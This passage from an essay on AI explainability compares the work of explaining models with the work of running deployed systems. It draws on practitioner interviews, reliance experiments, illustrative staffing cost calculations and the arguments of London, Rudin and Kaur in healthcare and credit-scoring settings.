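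The interviews suggest several reasons for this. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and three organisations worried that an explanation could leak information about the model or its training data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation took too long, and it mostly found extreme cases that influenced everyone's premium, so they had little in common with the driver who was asking.

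Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that explaining a model often involved several people. They describe *builders* who make the model, *breakers* who look for its weaknesses and *consumers* who use its outputs. These people compared their ideas of how the model worked, and the explanations helped them trust one another as well as the model. An engineer who can show a risk manager why a score changed may get approval more quickly, even if the explanation reveals no fault.

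Both sets of interviews are now more than six years old. Neither was a random sample, and the monitoring vendor Fiddler led some of Bhatt and colleagues' interviews. More recent research focuses more on the people who deal with outputs every day. The bank employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted reasons they could pass on to the customers they had to face. This is evidence that decision-makers want such reasons, but it doesn't establish that banks now widely supply them.

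Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, uses four levels to rank how much organisational effort explanations require. The ranking is based on earlier theory and two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which AI warns technicians that a machine may soon fail. Herrmann ranks quality management, which overlaps with monitoring, on the same levels.

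| Organisational effort | Explanations | Quality management |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or low | Hardly needed once the system is in use | Testing at the start and little afterwards |
| Medium | Individual professionals use them in exceptional cases | Regular checks at individual workstations |
| High | Teams work them out together or for customers, with help from specialists | Checking is a shared task |
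| Very high | The whole organisation uses them to justify decisions, including to partners | Checking is a continuous part of every relevant process |

The software could be the same at every level. A technician who glances at a list of suspicious sensors spends a minute on it, while a 30-minute meeting of four people to agree on what the list means takes two hours of staff time. Herrmann's ranking helps show where the labour comes from, but it contains no measured hours, and "high" in one column need not mean as much work as "high" in the other.

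### Whether explanations make checking easier

A good explanation should help a person accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice *over-reliance* and rejecting correct advice *under-reliance*. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other, so more agreement with the model is not necessarily an improvement.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online as they made decisions about tutoring. Some saw no AI suggestions. Others saw a suggested label, either alone or with written reasoning or highlighted text. When the AI was wrong, people made more mistakes with a suggestion than without one, even when it included reasoning or highlights. With a wrong label alone, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%.

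*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports more mixed results. The AI in the study combined several kinds of data and was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw what it had concluded from each kind of data, with explanations. The fuller display made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was right. They followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the overall advice, and overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%.

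Because the AI was usually right, the share of appropriate decisions still rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%. In 1,000 decisions, the fuller display would lead people to accept 72 more correct outputs and 21 more wrong ones. An operator would gain if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, but would lose if accepting a wrong output were more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. A film recommendation service could accept that trade-off, but a hospital using AI to detect cancer might not.

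Hong and colleagues review two earlier findings that support the same conclusion. Data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. In another experiment, seeing how a model worked may have made people less able to correct its mistakes. This overlaps with automation bias, but the explanation itself seems to add to the effect, perhaps because a page of reasons looks as if somebody has already checked it.

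Explanations have also helped. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of being right. Participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance, compared with showing only the AI's answer, when the task was hard to do alone or the answer was hard to check. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned a bigger bonus. In a separate test, people gave up some of their pay to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to follow.

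These results are consistent with each other if the effort needed to find an error is what matters. A bar chart showing that income contributed three points to a loan applicant's risk gives the loan officer nothing to check. If the screen shows "income: £2,400 a month, from the payroll service" next to a link to the payslip, she can find any mismatch between the two in a few seconds. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, similarly distinguishes helping people examine the evidence themselves from helping them understand the AI system. The evidence is likely to be more useful to most loan officers, and an operator can often provide it without an explanation method.

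An important limitation of the maze experiments is that anyone can check a maze's solution by following the path. A loan officer can't check a prediction of default this way, because the outcome isn't known yet. She can check the facts behind the prediction, but the prediction can be badly wrong even if those facts are correct.

### Comparing the two kinds of work

Explaining a model and running a system overlap when a fault occurs. Most of the time, they differ in almost everything that affects staffing.

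| | Explaining a model | Running a deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Why did the model give this output? | Is the system still doing its job, and what should staff do now? |
| Timing | Mostly before release, then after a fault or complaint | For as long as the system is in use |
| Skills | Statistics or knowledge of model internals, and enough subject knowledge to notice an odd reason | Knowledge of the data feeds, the daily work and the people affected |
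| Recurrence | Choosing and building a method once, then rechecking it for each new version | Regular checks, plus work on each case and incident |
| Typical failure | A convincing reason that doesn't match what the model did | A fault that nobody notices or has the authority to repair |

Explanations can also stay the same while a system gets worse. If interest rates rise and cause more borrowers to default, a credit-scoring model still gives the same applicant the same score for the same reasons. An engineer who compares this month's explanations with last year's will therefore find nothing wrong.

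Whether an explanation tool saves more time than it takes to build and maintain depends mainly on how often people need it. For example, a team might spend 300 hours building a tool that saves 30 minutes on each of 400 investigations a year. The tool would save 200 hours a year, making up for the building time in 18 months, before upkeep. If rechecking the tool after each retraining takes 80 hours a year, the net saving falls to 120 hours a year, and making up the building time takes two and a half years. With only 100 investigations a year, the tool would save 50 hours but need 80 hours of rechecking, so it would never save time overall.

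The Mayo Clinic's palliative care model had 14 recorded incidents in just under four years. An explanation tool that saved 30 minutes on each would have saved about two hours a year, and most of the incidents were infrastructure faults that a model explanation would not have helped anyone find. A platform that serves 50 models, or a bank that investigates several complaints every day, has a much stronger reason to use such a tool.

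The calculation changes again if every decision-maker has to read an explanation. Suppose the lender shows one for each of the 400 applications that reach loan officers every week, and each takes a minute to read. The officers would spend about 347 hours a year reading them. If the explanation saves five minutes in one case out of ten, it recovers about 173 hours, only half of the time spent reading. Showing explanations only on request would probably save time overall. The lender might still choose to show every explanation, because a wrongly refused applicant may care more about the reason for the refusal than about the lender's hours.

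These figures are invented. None of the studies discussed here measured both kinds of work in the same organisation. The Stanford and Mayo Clinic figures cover hours spent on auditing and monitoring but not on explaining the models, the interpretability researchers did not run the systems they studied, and Herrmann ranked effort without timing it. An organisation could answer the question for itself by logging the hours it spends on explanations for a year and recording which investigations those explanations shortened.

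### Three positions on what explanation is worth

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that in medicine, whether a model works matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers understood how it relieved pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors have also adopted treatments on the strength of a convincing theory, and trials later showed that the treatments didn't work. London concluded that a hospital could harm patients by choosing a less accurate model because it was easier to explain, and that it should instead test models carefully for their intended use.

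Sepsis Watch fits this view well. It gave scores without reasons, and nurses and doctors at Duke found better grounds for a decision in the patient's record. Explaining a model also takes time that could be spent testing it on another group of patients.

The weakness of London's position is that a test covers only the conditions in which it was run. A model's inputs change when a laboratory adopts a new code, while aspirin stays the same. Penn's mortality model could have passed every test before the pandemic and still missed many patients in 2020. Relying on tests therefore requires continued monitoring, and monitoring accuracy often means waiting for outcomes, whereas an explanation is available on the first day. It might have shown a reviewer that the model treated a lack of recent blood tests as a sign of good health, and a doctor could have objected to that before the pandemic. But somebody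 would have had to look at the right cases and see why the pattern mattered.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts after-the-fact explanations but draws a different conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argued that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it in some cases, since an explanation that was always right would amount to the model itself. If a simple stand-in agrees with the lender's model on 90% of applications, it misdescribes about 200 of the 2,000 the lender receives each week, and nobody can tell which ones from the stand-in alone.

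Rudin wanted developers to build from the start models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points system. She argued that this need not reduce accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and number of past offences, a simple model often performs about as well as a complicated one. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and criminal history predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

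Using readable models would move much of the work to the development stage. Rudin acknowledged that they can take considerable computing and expert time to develop. Afterward, nobody has to choose a baseline or check whether random sampling has changed the explanation, and a loan officer can recalculate an odd-looking score by hand. For credit scoring and many hospital risk scores, readable models seem the right choice whenever a fair test shows no meaningful loss of accuracy. A developer who prefers a complicated model should at least have to run that test.

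It applies less easily to models that work with scans or ordinary language, where there are no meaningful columns. Hong and colleagues note that even a transparent model becomes hard to follow if it has hundreds of rules or variables. Readability also doesn't protect a system from bad data, since a points system would have been just as wrong about the applicants whose take-home pay arrived in place of their full pay.

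A third position is that explaining and running a system depend on each other, so an organisation that neglects one gets little from the other. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) make part of this case in *Sensible AI*. They imagine a doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis and the symptoms that influenced it most. The explanation leaves out that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, that the model had few similar patients to learn from, and that nurses have noticed something relevant in the visiting family. Kaur and colleagues argue that improving the explanation will never be enough, because what people understand also depends on their experience, their colleagues and their organisation. They suggest having each member of the care team review a diagnosis alone before discussing it, and asking anyone who disregards the prediction to give a reason.

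Monitoring can also depend on explanation. Naveed and colleagues list changes in feature attribution among the things an operator can monitor, and one organisation told Bhatt and colleagues that it wanted to compare how much each input had drifted with how much the model relied on it. Suppose the type of phone that applicants use has a population stability index of 0.30 and accounts for 1% of the model's attributions, while income has an index of 0.08 and accounts for 40%. By the usual cut-offs, only the change in phones deserves attention. An analyst who also has the attributions would look at income first.

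That use requires well-maintained records. The analyst has to know which version of the model produced the attributions and what "income" meant when the developer trained that version. Someone also has to recalculate the attributions after the model is retrained. If nobody maintains the explanation tool, investigators can end up examining the wrong input.

This third position describes everyday practice better than the other two, but it is less help in setting a budget, because almost any spending on explanations can be defended as support for monitoring, and vice versa. Running a model also depends less on explaining it than the reverse. Duke ran a useful system without explaining its scores, but an explained model is no use to a patient if it has no working data feed, no one to read its outputs and no way to correct it. A hospital that can afford only one more member of staff should therefore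 usually hire someone to run its models, unless its investigators can point to specific faults they missed because they didn't know what a model was relying on.
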